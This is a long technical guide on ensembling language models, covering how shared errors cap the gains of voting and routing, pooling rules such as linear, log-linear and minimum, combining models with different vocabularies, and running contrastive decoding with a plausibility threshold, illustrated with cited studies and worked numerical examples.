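For comparison, Chen fitted a statistical model in which each language model has a hidden score on every problem and fails when the score falls below a threshold. The scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between each pair of models is set to match the observed overlap in their failures. The fitted model predicts an all-wrong rate of 2.3%. A simpler version with one average correlation predicts 2.1%. The observed rate is about 2.5 times the simpler version's prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4.

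Such a calculation has to use the correlation of the hidden scores, which averaged 0.78, rather than the correlation of the right/wrong records, which was 0.53. Putting 0.53 into the model gives a prediction of 0.16% and a 32-fold gap. Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis contained this mistake.

The remaining gap is probably due to a small set of questions that every model gets wrong, like those that all the judges missed in the earlier voting example. If this set makes up a share π of the questions, and each model fails independently with probability α on the others, the all-wrong rate of m models is π + (1 − π)α^m. With π = 5% and α = 30%, the rate is 13.6% for two models, 5.2% for five and 5.0% for twenty, so adding models beyond the first few hardly helps. A statistical model based on pairwise correlations instead predicts that the rate keeps falling towards zero. In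 Chen's data, the gap between prediction and observation grew steadily with the number of models, from no difference at two models to a factor of 2.5 at 67.

Other tests gave these results:

| Test | Models | All models wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
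| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The last two rows show how much the format matters on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chen removed the answer options and asked the same questions again. Among the models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and joint failures appeared where there had been none. Much of this is due to guessing. If 52 models guess at random among four options, at least one is almost certain to be right, so an all-wrong rate of zero on multiple-choice questions does not show that any model knew the answer.

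The size of the free-response figure is less certain than its direction because it depends on how the answers were graded. A panel of five language models graded them by majority vote. When Chen required all five judges to accept an answer, the all-wrong rate rose to 24.1%, and when one judge was enough, it fell to 3.8%. The figures also may not hold for stronger models, which may leave fewer problems unsolved. The pool excluded versions built to reason at length before answering, and its best model solved only 83.6% of MATH-500.

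Faulty questions and wrong answer keys can also produce joint failures, because correct answers are then marked wrong. For the programming test, Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the grader. Such errors are not always the main cause, however. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimation, an audit flagged 5.5% of questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

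### From a labelled sample to a bound on the gain

The ceiling becomes useful before anyone builds a router or a voting system. Chen's procedure is to run all the candidate models on a labelled sample, count the questions that every model missed, and compute an exact binomial confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval, which most statistics packages include). With high confidence, the gain over the best single model is then at most

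1 − lower limit of the all-wrong rate − accuracy of the best model

For MATH-500 this is 1 − 0.030 − 0.836, or 13.4 percentage points. If that is less than the gain needed to justify the extra cost, the system is not worth building.

The calculation treats the best model's accuracy as exact, although it is estimated from the same 330 problems. A simple way to allow for this is to count the problems that the best model missed and some other model solved. The best model missed 54 problems, and no model solved 17 of those, which leaves 37 of 330, or 11.2%. The 95% interval for that share extends up to about 15%, which is the safer bound.

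Even when the bound is high, a router may capture little of the possible gain. On an easier mix of benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. Chen trained a router that captured 9% of the possible gain on new questions, with an interval that included zero. Two more elaborate routers did worse than always using the best model, and a language model that received descriptions of all 15 sent every question to the best one. Apparently, it is hard to predict from a question's wording which model will get it right.

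Voting did no better in this pool. Across all 455 groups of three models, a majority vote scored on average 2 points below the group's best member on the easier mix and 10 points below it on a harder benchmark. Using different models helped only when they were similarly accurate. Three such models beat three samples from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points, and the gain was positive in all 60 random splits of the data. On MATH-500 the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

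### When some model is right and the vote is wrong

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute this gap to correlated errors. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

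Shared errors probably explain much of the result, but the models' unequal quality also contributes. The weakest model scored 0.577, and its vote counted as much as the best model's. The vote beat the average model score of 0.746 by about ten points and outscored 11 of the 15 models. A vote among the four strongest models would help separate the two causes.

The 98.4% figure does not support the paper's remark that the collective "knows" the answer. If fifteen models guessed independently at random, at least one would be correct on 98.7% of four-option questions.

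Manrique and colleagues examined the only five questions that all 15 models got wrong. On two of them the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid in favour of a more concrete answer. One question depended on a document the models had not been given, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. At least two of the five shared errors therefore reflect problems with the test more than with the models.

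### Choosing models that fail differently

Choosing models from different developers does little to vary their mistakes. In Chen's pool of 15 models, the error correlation on the easier mix was 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On the harder benchmark, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. In the Colombian study, models gave similar answers mainly when their accuracy was similar, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

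Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success with a measure that needs no labelled questions. Their idea is that models that construct text in similar ways will also fail in similar ways. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended chat prompts, and compared the responses with a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is two responses joined end to end, the distance between them is

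(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

A compressor saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two responses with a similar structure take up little more space compressed together than one does alone. If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 750 bytes together, the distance between them is (750 − 400) / 500 = 0.70.

This distance also depends on the length of the responses and on which characters they contain. To remove these effects, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of each response, recomputed the distances, and subtracted the distances that the shuffled versions predicted. The remainder reflects the order and structure of the text. The correction is essential because without it, greater distance was associated with slightly more shared mistakes.

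After the correction, pairs that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with accuracy and differences in meaning held constant. The average rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), but it weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 with better measures of meaning, so the relationship is modest.

Tieman and Markou then took the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible groups of five models and compared them with equally accurate groups. In their majority vote, a group gives an answer only if at least three of its five members agree. In the plurality vote, the most common answer wins and ties go unanswered. The results are averages over the ten benchmarks:

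| Per 100 questions | Selected for diversity | Equally accurate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Majority vote: correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Plurality vote: wrong answers | 14.6 | 15.7 |
| Plurality vote: correct answers | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Average member: correct answers | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Best member: correct answers | 84.7 | 84.4 |

Under majority vote, selection removed 1.3 wrong answers per 100 questions (95% interval 0.4 to 2.2), or about a tenth of the wrong answers. It reduced wrong answers on every benchmark, by amounts ranging from 0.2 per 100 questions on two of the easier ones to 4.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. But on that benchmark the selected groups also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, because they left 5.5 more unanswered.

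This is good evidence that some groups of models fail on the same questions less often than others of the same quality, and that a developer can find these groups without labels. But the effect is much smaller than the gap between a vote and the best member. Even in the diverse groups, the plurality vote was 6.6 points behind the best member, which Tieman and Markou had identified on separate questions. The method is most useful when nobody has the labelled data to identify the best model, or when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. The test used the same 38 models throughout, so it does not show how well the measure works for new ones.

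### A measuring procedure

1. Collect labelled questions that resemble the intended use, in the same format. If the system will write free-form answers, multiple-choice questions will make joint failure look too rare.
2. Remove false sources of agreement. If the questions have to be multiple choice, ask each one several times with the options in rotated positions, and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and traced the largest pattern in their joint errors, apart from overall skill, to a preference for certain answer letters. One small model answered "A" in 81% of its replies. With four rotations, a guess based on a fixed letter preference succeeds at most once in 256 times. Ali also recommends giving each sampled answer its own random seed and checking for near-duplicate models,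 such as successive releases of the same one.
3. Grade the answers and read every question that all the models missed, to find faulty questions, wrong keys and grading errors. In Chen's study, an early grader misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points because it mishandled long answers.
4. Choose the best single model on one half of the questions. On the other half, count the questions that all models missed and those that the best model missed but another got right. For a vote, also record how often wrong models agree.
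5. Compute the upper limit on the gain. If it is large enough to be worth pursuing, test the actual scheme against the best model on the second half.

These counts are more precise when there are more questions. The table gives 95% intervals for the all-wrong rate, and its sample sizes include only the questions in the half used for measurement.

| Questions | Interval if all models miss 5% | Upper limit if they jointly miss none |
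|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6–11.3% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 2.8–8.1% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.7–6.5% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 4.1–6.0% | 0.2% |

A few hundred questions are enough to tell whether two models rarely or commonly fail together. Measuring how often their answers match when both are wrong takes many more, because only the questions both models miss count. If both are wrong on 3% of questions, a set of 300 yields nine such cases. If the answers match in six of those nine, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. Estimating the rate to within ten points takes about 100 cases, or more than 3,000 questions.

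Comparing a vote with the best model also takes many questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain g at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs roughly 7.8 × d / g² questions, where d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two is right. With d = 10%, detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 2,000 questions. With the same d and the 305 questions of the Colombian benchmark, the test would reliably detect only differences of about five points or more.

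## Choosing a rule for combining models: average, product, minimum or vote

Combining several models is worth trying if they are similarly accurate and tend to fail on different questions. The rules for combining them differ mainly in how they handle disagreement. An average can rank a token highly because a single model gives it a very high probability, whereas a product or a minimum does so only if every model gives it a reasonable probability.

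### One family of rules

Chan and colleagues express most of the common rules as a single formula, the generalized mean. With weights wₖ that sum to one, the combined probability of token v is

p(v) = (Σ wₖ pₖ(v)^τ)^(1/τ) / Z

where Z rescales the results to sum to one and the developer chooses τ. Setting τ to 1 gives the linear pool, and letting it approach zero gives the log-linear pool. (Chan and colleagues call the second rule a product, but their weights sum to one, unlike those of a product of experts.) As τ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the lowest probability that any model gives the token. As τ rises towards infinity, it approaches the highest.

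Each rule produces the best compromise between the models under a particular divergence. The table lists these divergences and shows the results of applying the rules, with equal weights, to the two earlier cases about the capital of Australia. The χ² divergence, χ²(a‖b), is the sum of (a − b)² / b over all tokens.

| Rule | τ | What the rule minimizes | Canberra, different mistakes | Canberra, same mistake |
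|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | Largest log ratio of pool to model | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | χ²(pool‖model) | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Log-linear pool | 0 | KL(pool‖model) | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Linear pool | 1 | KL(model‖pool) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | χ²(model‖pool) | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Maximum | +∞ | Largest log ratio of model to pool | 0.29 | 0.31 |

When the models make different mistakes, a lower τ is better. The minimum gives Canberra 0.67, while the maximum ranks it behind Sydney and Melbourne, which get 0.36 each. When the models share a mistake, a higher τ is better, although no rule in the family ranks Canberra first.

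### The veto

When τ is at or below zero, a token's combined probability is zero if any one model gives it zero probability, however high its probability under the other models. This follows from the direction of the divergence, since KL(pool‖model) is infinite if the pool gives any probability to a token that has zero probability under the model.

A probability close to zero has nearly the same effect. Suppose one model gives three tokens 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.0001, 0.50 and 0.4999. The linear pool puts the first token at 0.45, ahead of the other two, while the log-linear pool puts it at 0.03.

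The veto is useful when most bad tokens get a low probability from at least one model. It does harm when a model gives a correct token, such as an unusual name, almost no probability because the model hasn't learned it. Setting a minimum probability for every token prevents exact zeros but does little else. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the minimum has to be far below 0.00001, or the minimums alone would use up most of the probability.

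### The ceiling on a sampled average

No single model can veto an answer in a linear pool, but sampling complete answers from the pool cannot give a higher expected accuracy than the best model. Sampling a complete answer from the weighted average of the models' distributions is equivalent to picking one model at random, in proportion to the weights, and sampling from it. Chan and colleagues show that the expected accuracy is therefore the weighted average of the models' accuracies. For example, two equally weighted models with accuracies of 80% and 60% give 70%.

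The log-linear pool can give an answer a higher probability than any of the individual models does. In the example where the models make different mistakes, each model gives Canberra a probability of 0.40, and the pool gives it 0.47.

The ceiling does not apply to greedy decoding either. In the same case, greedy decoding from the average always answers "Canberra", although one model alone would answer "Sydney" and the other "Melbourne". The proof also does not cover sampling from an average at every token, which is equivalent to picking a new model at each position.

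### Adjusting the models before or after pooling

Developers often adjust a model's probabilities before using them, for example by ruling out tokens that would break a required format. When combining models, they can adjust each model's probabilities before pooling them or adjust the pooled probabilities afterwards. A combining rule is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same result. The name refers to Bayes' rule, which adjusts probabilities in the same way, by multiplying each one by a factor and then rescaling.

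Suppose new information rules out Melbourne in the case where the models make different mistakes. Removing Melbourne from each model's answers leaves Canberra at 0.44 in the first and 0.80 in the second, which average to 0.62. Averaging first and then removing Melbourne gives 0.57. The log-linear pool gives 0.64 in either order.

The difference comes from the rescaling. Removing Melbourne leaves the first model with a total of 0.90 and the second with 0.50, so they need different rescaling factors. These factors change the models' relative weights in an arithmetic average, but in a geometric average they multiply every token's score by the same amount and cancel out.

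A combining rule is externally Bayesian if updating each model on the same evidence and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then updating. Among rules that apply the same formula to every token, essentially only weighted geometric averages whose exponents sum to one have this property. These include contrastive decoding, whose exponents are 1+β and −β, but not the product of experts. With two models, halving a token's probability in each before multiplying divides its score by four instead of two.

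### Double counting

In 1999, Geoffrey Hinton proposed the product of experts, which multiplies the probabilities of models that are trained together and can adjust to one another. Separately trained language models have not adjusted to one another, so if they learned from the same text, multiplying their probabilities counts the same evidence more than once.

Suppose two identical models each give a wrong token a probability of 0.50, the right one 0.30 and a third 0.20. The second model adds no information, and a log-linear pool with weights that sum to one correctly leaves the wrong token at 0.50. Multiplying the probabilities and renormalizing raises it to 0.25 / 0.38, or 0.66, and with five identical models it reaches 0.92. Multiplying n copies of a model has the same effect as dividing its temperature by n.

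Double counting, like a change of temperature, does not affect greedy decoding, because the product of two models and their equally weighted log-linear pool always rank the same token first. It does affect sampling, log loss, and any system that acts on the combined model's confidence.

Even independent evidence does not justify simple multiplication. Suppose that an answer has a probability of 1% before anyone reads anything, and that two models, each given a different document, both put it at 50%. If the documents are independent evidence, the correct figure is 99%. Multiplying and rescaling gives only 50%, because it counts the initial 1% twice. The correct formula divides by the initial probability once:

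p(v) ∝ p₁(v) × p₂(v) / p₀(v)

Here p₀ is the distribution without either document. The exponents are 1, 1 and −1, so they again sum to one.

### Estimating the weights

The most direct way to set the weights is to minimize log loss on held-out text. For both the linear and the log-linear pool, this loss is convex in the weights, so a standard optimizer will not get stuck in a poor local minimum.

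A simple procedure works for the linear pool:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. For each correct token, compute each model's share of the weighted probability. If two equally weighted models give the token 0.40 and 0.10, their shares are 0.80 and 0.20.
3. Set each model's new weight to its average share, and repeat until the weights stop changing.

In a log-linear pool, an overconfident model has too much influence, so it makes sense to fit each model's temperature first. The developer can then let the sum of the weights vary. If the models are well calibrated, a best-fitting sum near one suggests that they mostly repeat the same evidence, and a higher sum suggests that each adds some evidence of its own.

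With few labelled examples, equal weights are a safer starting point, because errors in estimating the weights can hurt performance more than the weights improve it. Chan and colleagues used equal weights in their main experiments. They also mention PackLLM, which needs no labelled answers because it weights each model by how well it predicts the text so far.

A vote can have weights too. If the models answer yes/no questions and make mistakes independently, the best weight for a model with accuracy a is log(a / (1 − a)). This gives 2.20 for an accuracy of 90% and 1.10 for 75%, so the better model counts as much as two of the weaker ones. If the weaker models tend to make the same mistakes, their combined weight should be lower.

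### The measure determines the rule

Each rule minimizes a different divergence, so the choice depends partly on how the developer measures success. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) derives a matching rule for each of several measures by finding the prediction with the lowest average loss relative to the models' predictions. The matching rule is the arithmetic mean for squared error, the median for absolute error, the log-linear pool for log loss, and a majority vote for the error rate.

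For squared error, log loss and several other measures, the matching rule gives an exact breakdown of the expected loss:

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the unavoidable part of the error. Bias is the error of a model's typical prediction over many training runs, and variance is how much its predictions change from run to run. Diversity is the average divergence between the pool and its members. For log loss, this is Heskes's ambiguity averaged over training runs.

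Increasing diversity always lowers the loss if bias and variance stay the same, but they rarely do. Wood and colleagues compared groups of small neural networks with groups of larger ones at recognizing handwritten digits. The small networks were much more diverse, but the larger ones had a lower combined loss because each network was better. Adding weak models to increase diversity can therefore make a group worse.

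The breakdown also shows that if models differ only through randomness in training, combining them with the matching rule reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. Reducing bias requires models whose typical predictions differ.

Wood and colleagues do not claim that the matching rule performs best, and for log loss it sometimes does not. The linear pool is also never worse than the average member. Its advantage over that average is the log of the ratio between the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the probabilities that the models give the correct token. The log-linear pool's advantage is −log Z, where Z is the sum of the geometric means over all tokens. In the Canberra example, these are the gains over the average member:

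| | Linear pool | Log-linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Different mistakes | 0 | 0.17 |
| Same mistake | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The log-linear pool does better when the models agree about the correct token and disagree about the wrong ones, while the linear pool does better when they disagree mainly about the correct token. A developer can compute each rule's gain on held-out text and choose the rule with the higher average.

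However, a lower loss does not guarantee better output. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) averaged the outputs of image generators at each step of generation. This usually lowered the training loss but did not consistently improve image quality. In one test with four models trained on pictures of faces, the average did not beat the best single model.

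### When disagreement hurts a vote

Under majority voting, diversity can increase errors. Wood and colleagues describe earlier work that separates good from bad diversity on questions with two possible answers. Let the disagreement on a question be the share of models that differ from the majority. Then:

- if the majority is right, vote error = average error − disagreement
- if the majority is wrong, vote error = average error + disagreement

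Suppose that five models split three to two, so 40% of them disagree with the majority. If the three are right, the models' average error is 40% and the majority vote has no error, so the disagreement is useful. If the three are wrong, the average error is 60% and the vote's error is 100%. The same disagreement then adds 40 points of error, because the vote discards two correct answers.

Chen's two groups of three models from the previous section show the same effect across a whole test. In both groups, each model is wrong on half of the questions and the disagreement averages 25%. The disagreement is all good in group B, so the vote is wrong on 25% of the questions, and all bad in group A, so the vote is wrong on 75%. Wood and colleagues prove that the effect of diversity on the error rate depends on the correct answers, whatever the combining rule. Disagreement among unlabelled answers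 therefore cannot show whether a vote will help.

One advantage of voting over pooling is that it ignores differences in confidence. Suppose one model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, while two others each give the right answer 0.60 and the wrong one 0.40. The average gives the wrong answer 0.60 and the log-linear pool gives it 0.78, but the right answer wins the vote two to one. If the first model's confidence were justified, the vote would be the worse choice. Voting is therefore most attractive when the models' probabilities are unavailable or poorly calibrated.

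### Models with different tokens

The pooling rules require every model to give a probability to the same set of tokens. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*, combined Qwen2.5-3B, which has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, with Falcon3-7B, which has 131,072. The two vocabularies share only 63,552 tokens.

One simple way to combine two models with different vocabularies is to take all the tokens from both and give a model's missing tokens a probability of zero. Under the product rule, a token that either model lacks then has a combined probability of zero, so only tokens in both vocabularies can be chosen.

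Chijiwa and colleagues instead convert each model to the shared vocabulary without changing the probabilities of complete texts. Suppose a model gives the single token "Sofia" 0.60 and the token "So" 0.10, and the shared vocabulary contains "So" and "fia" but not "Sofia". The converted model gives "So" 0.60 + 0.10, or 0.70. After "So", it gives "fia" a probability of 0.60 / 0.70, or 0.86. An exact conversion takes too much computation, so the method uses only the 300 most probable tokens at each step.

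The table gives percent accuracy with greedy decoding. "Average" is the linear pool, and ACPBench tests reasoning about plans and actions.

| | GSM8K | MATH | ACPBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B alone | 71.3 | 27.9 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| Falcon3-7B alone | 76.7 | 26.1 | 36.3 | 42.7 |
| Product, missing tokens set to zero | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 1.9 |
| Average, missing tokens set to zero | 80.7 | 30.9 | 25.7 | 42.7 |
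| Product, converted models | 81.1 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 42.0 |
| Average, converted models | 81.9 | 31.6 | 36.7 | 42.6 |

When missing tokens counted as zero, the product failed badly, while the average worked on three of the four tests. With converted models, the two rules performed about equally well. Differences of one or two points mean little, because the MATH and ACPBench tests used only 700 questions each and the MMLU-Pro test used 1,400.

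Combining the models probably added only two or three points of the four- or five-point gain over Falcon alone on GSM8K. When Chijiwa and colleagues converted Falcon to several smaller vocabularies without adding a second model, its accuracy rose from 76.7% to about 79%. Conversion doesn't change the probabilities of complete texts, but it can change which text greedy decoding chooses.

The results also depended on which models were paired. On GSM8K, the product of Phi2-3B and Yi1.5-6B scored 61.6%, compared with 56.7% and 51.9% for the models alone. The product of OLMo2-13B and Falcon3-7B scored 69.4%, lower than either OLMo (71.9%) or Falcon alone.

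### Combining tokens or whole strings

Even when models share a vocabulary, developers have to choose between applying a rule at every token and applying it to complete texts. Chan and colleagues measured the difference in the earlier example of a favourite physicist and author. They used GPT-2 to generate 200 completions and scored each one both ways. They also scored the completions after a prompt that states the goal directly, "My favorite physicist and author is". The complete-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the scores from this direct prompt. The token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

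A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that both prompts give the first token "a" a probability of 0.20 and "Carl" 0.02. After "Carl", both give "Sagan" 0.90. After "a", the prompts favour different continuations, and the best shared one gets only 0.01 from each. Multiplying whole strings gives "Carl Sagan" (0.02 × 0.90)² = 0.000324 and the best phrase beginning with "a" (0.20 × 0.01)² = 0.000004, so "Carl Sagan" is 81 times as probable. Multiplying token by token makes "a" 100 times as probable as "Carl" at the first step. The later disagreement does not affect that choice, because the rule rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every position.

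Nobody can compute the string-level distribution exactly, since there are infinitely many possible strings. Chan and colleagues approximate it with sequential Monte Carlo:

1. Start several partial texts, known as particles. The main experiments used ten.
2. Extend each text by one token, sampled from the token-level combination.
3. Multiply the text's weight by the sum of the combined scores before rescaling. This sum is small where the models disagree, so texts that lead to disagreement lose weight.
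4. When the weights become very unequal, copy the heavily weighted texts and drop the others.

When models use different tokens, the same procedure works on bytes, the units in which computers store text.

### Results on five tasks

Chan and colleagues tested this method with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters). The tasks were sorting words, writing SQL queries, producing data in a required JSON format, solving GSM8K problems and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Each test used 100 examples and five random seeds. In the main experiment, they combined two prompts given to the same model. The table shows the change in expected accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the better prompt alone. Each cell lists the log-linear pool first and the linear pool second.

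| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | +4.1 / +0.4 | +2.2 / −4.0 | +2.3 / +1.1 |
| SQL queries | +5.0 / +2.4 | +1.7 / −2.1 | −0.7 / −2.8 |
| JSON format | +2.8 / +0.8 | −0.4 / −0.4 | −0.7 / −1.7 |
| GSM8K | +4.5 / −0.2 | −7.6 / −9.8 | +17.7 / −11.5 |
| MMLU | −3.8 / −8.6 | −0.5 / −1.4 | −1.9 / −3.0 |

The log-linear pool matched or beat the linear pool in all 15 cases. It beat the better single prompt in eight cases, and the minimum did so in nine. These results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which reports consistent gains everywhere except MMLU. The linear pool sometimes exceeded its theoretical ceiling, presumably because ten particles give only a rough approximation.

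Chan and colleagues suggest that combining two prompts helps most when both are moderately successful on the same example, because the combined output can then favor what they have in common. If one prompt already succeeds or both fail, combining them helps little. This may explain the losses on MMLU, since two prompts to the same model probably produce most of the same factual errors.

The unusually large gain for Phi on GSM8K may be misleading. Phi scored only 15.4% and 5.3% with its two prompts on problems that the smaller models mostly solved, which suggests a problem with the prompts or the answer format.

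The baseline is also weak because it is the accuracy of sampled answers, which can be much lower than that of greedy decoding. In tests by Chijiwa and colleagues, Falcon3-7B solved 76.7% of GSM8K problems with greedy decoding and 47.5% with sampling at a temperature of 1. The results therefore do not show that a pool would beat the best prompt with greedy decoding.

Combining outputs is also slower. On the JSON task, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per example, compared with 1.93 seconds with token-level combination and 4.62 seconds with ten particles. Combining different models byte by byte took 76 to 155 seconds.

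### Combining only at selected tokens

Long answers create a further problem for models that split text into different tokens. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a combination that selects "So" as the start of "Sofia". A model that normally writes "Sofia" as one token has rarely seen "So" in that position, so its next prediction may be nonsense. One error can lead to more, and the text can end in repeated garbage.

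Their method, SAFE, avoids this by combining only where it is safe and likely to matter. The best model drafts five tokens, and the other models check them in a single pass. SAFE combines the probabilities at a token only if two conditions hold:

- The text before the token ends at a boundary that every model's tokenization shares.
- The models do not already agree on the token. They count as agreeing if all the checking models rank it first or if its average probability is above one half.

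Yun and colleagues tested SAFE with UniTE, a method that averages the models' probabilities over their top tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, with the models reasoning step by step.

| Models | Best single model | UniTE at every token | UniTE with SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9 | 75.1 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 81.4 | 62.9 | 83.6 |
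| InternLM3-8B and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 82.9 | 80.3 | 83.1 |
| All three | 82.9 | 81.2 | 84.6 |

Combining models at every token was worse than using the best model alone in all four groups. SAFE combined models at fewer than 20% of tokens, and about 5% on mathematics, yet it was slightly better than the best model and ran at nearly the speed of a single model.

Mismatched tokens do not explain all of the loss in accuracy. Yun and colleagues also combined Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which split more than 99% of common English words into the same tokens. On GSM8K, UniTE scored 80.0% when it combined the models at every token and 84.1% with SAFE, both below the 85.9% that Qwen2 scored alone.

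The same study made a small comparison of averages for positions where no token had a combined probability above one half. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 82.7% when SAFE switched to the geometric mean, 82.4% when it applied a correction to the arithmetic mean, and 81.9% when it did neither. The geometric mean is a reasonable choice at such positions, but its advantage is too small to establish that it is better.

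### Mixing models or resampling the best one

A developer can combine several answers from the best model instead of answers from different models. In the original Mixture-of-Agents method, several models answer and another model merges their answers into one. Yun and colleagues note that Self-MoA, a 2025 variant that uses only the best model, sometimes outperforms a mixture of different models. They also mention Symbolic-MoE, which uses different models but selects them separately for each question.

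Repeated samples from one model keep its accuracy but also its systematic errors. Using different models can correct some of those errors, but the weaker models add their own.

Suppose two other models join the best model in a majority vote on yes/no questions, and the best model always gives the same answer to the same question, so resampling it gains nothing. If all three models make mistakes independently, the vote is more accurate than the best model alone when each of the others has odds of being right above the square root of the best model's odds. The others need more than 67% accuracy if the best model has 80%, and more than 75% if it has 90%. Shared errors usually raise these thresholds, and so does any gain from resampling the best model.

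The experiments are consistent with this. In Chen's tests, combining different models beat sampling the best one repeatedly only when the models were similarly accurate. In tests by Chan and colleagues, a log-linear pool of Llama and Phi scored 44.2% on word sorting, compared with 41.2% for two prompts to Llama. But on SQL queries, Qwen and Phi together scored 53.9%, below the 56.2% for two prompts to Qwen and the 54.5% for one. Phi alone scored only 36.4% on that task.

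Mixing models therefore makes sense only if their accuracies on the task are close. It also makes sense to compare the mixture with the same number of samples from the best model alone.

### Which rule suits which situation

| Situation | Rule to try first | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Similar accuracy, separate errors, same tokens | Log-linear pool with weights that sum to one | Check that no model vetoes correct tokens |
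| Some models lack knowledge that others have | Linear pool | Use greedy decoding, because sampling cannot beat the best model |
| The output has to be probable under every model or prompt | Minimum or log-linear pool over whole strings | Allow for the extra computation |
| Each model has seen different, independent evidence | Product divided by the shared starting distribution | Do not count common evidence twice |
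| Only final answers are available, or confidence is unreliable | Majority or weighted vote | Compare it with the best model on labelled questions |
| Long answers from models with different tokens | Pool only at shared boundaries where the models disagree | Test complete answers |
| One model is clearly better than the others | That model alone, or several samples from it | Check whether the extra samples help |
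| The models share most of their errors | None of these rules | Test contrastive decoding or use the best model |

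## Running contrastive decoding: choosing the expert, the amateur and the settings

If two models share most of their errors and one is clearly weaker, pooling their outputs will not help, but subtracting the weaker model's outputs from the stronger model's may. Contrastive decoding needs the full logits of both models, so it is usually limited to models that developers can run themselves. The models must also share a vocabulary (*Detoxification for LLM*, 2026).

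### The procedure

For each new token, the program does the following:

1. It gives both models the text so far and computes their logits for every token.
2. It finds the expert's most probable token and drops every token with less than α times that probability. In logits, α = 0.1 drops every token more than 2.3 below the top one.
3. For each remaining token, it computes (1+β) × expert logit − β × amateur logit.
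4. It picks the token with the highest score, or turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax and samples from them.
5. It adds the token to the text that both models read, and starts again.

The example of the Australian capital shows why step 2 is necessary. Suppose the vocabulary also contains a nonsense token, "xq", and the expert gives it a probability of 0.0001 and the amateur 0.000000001.

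| | Expert | Amateur | β = 0.5, no threshold | β = 1, no threshold | β = 1, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Melbourne | 0.0999 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| xq | 0.0001 | 0.000000001 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0 |

Both models give "xq" almost no probability, but the expert gives it 100,000 times as much as the amateur does, and subtraction favors tokens with a high ratio. At β = 1, greedy decoding would write "xq". At β = 0.5 it would still write "Canberra", but sampling at positions like this one would produce "xq" about one time in 40, compared with one in 10,000 for the expert alone. With α = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.05, which removes "xq" and keeps all three cities.

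Li and colleagues found a case of this where the right continuation was "1961". The token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the expert and 8 in 100 trillion under the amateur, which gave it the largest log ratio of any token. When they ran the method without the threshold, MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

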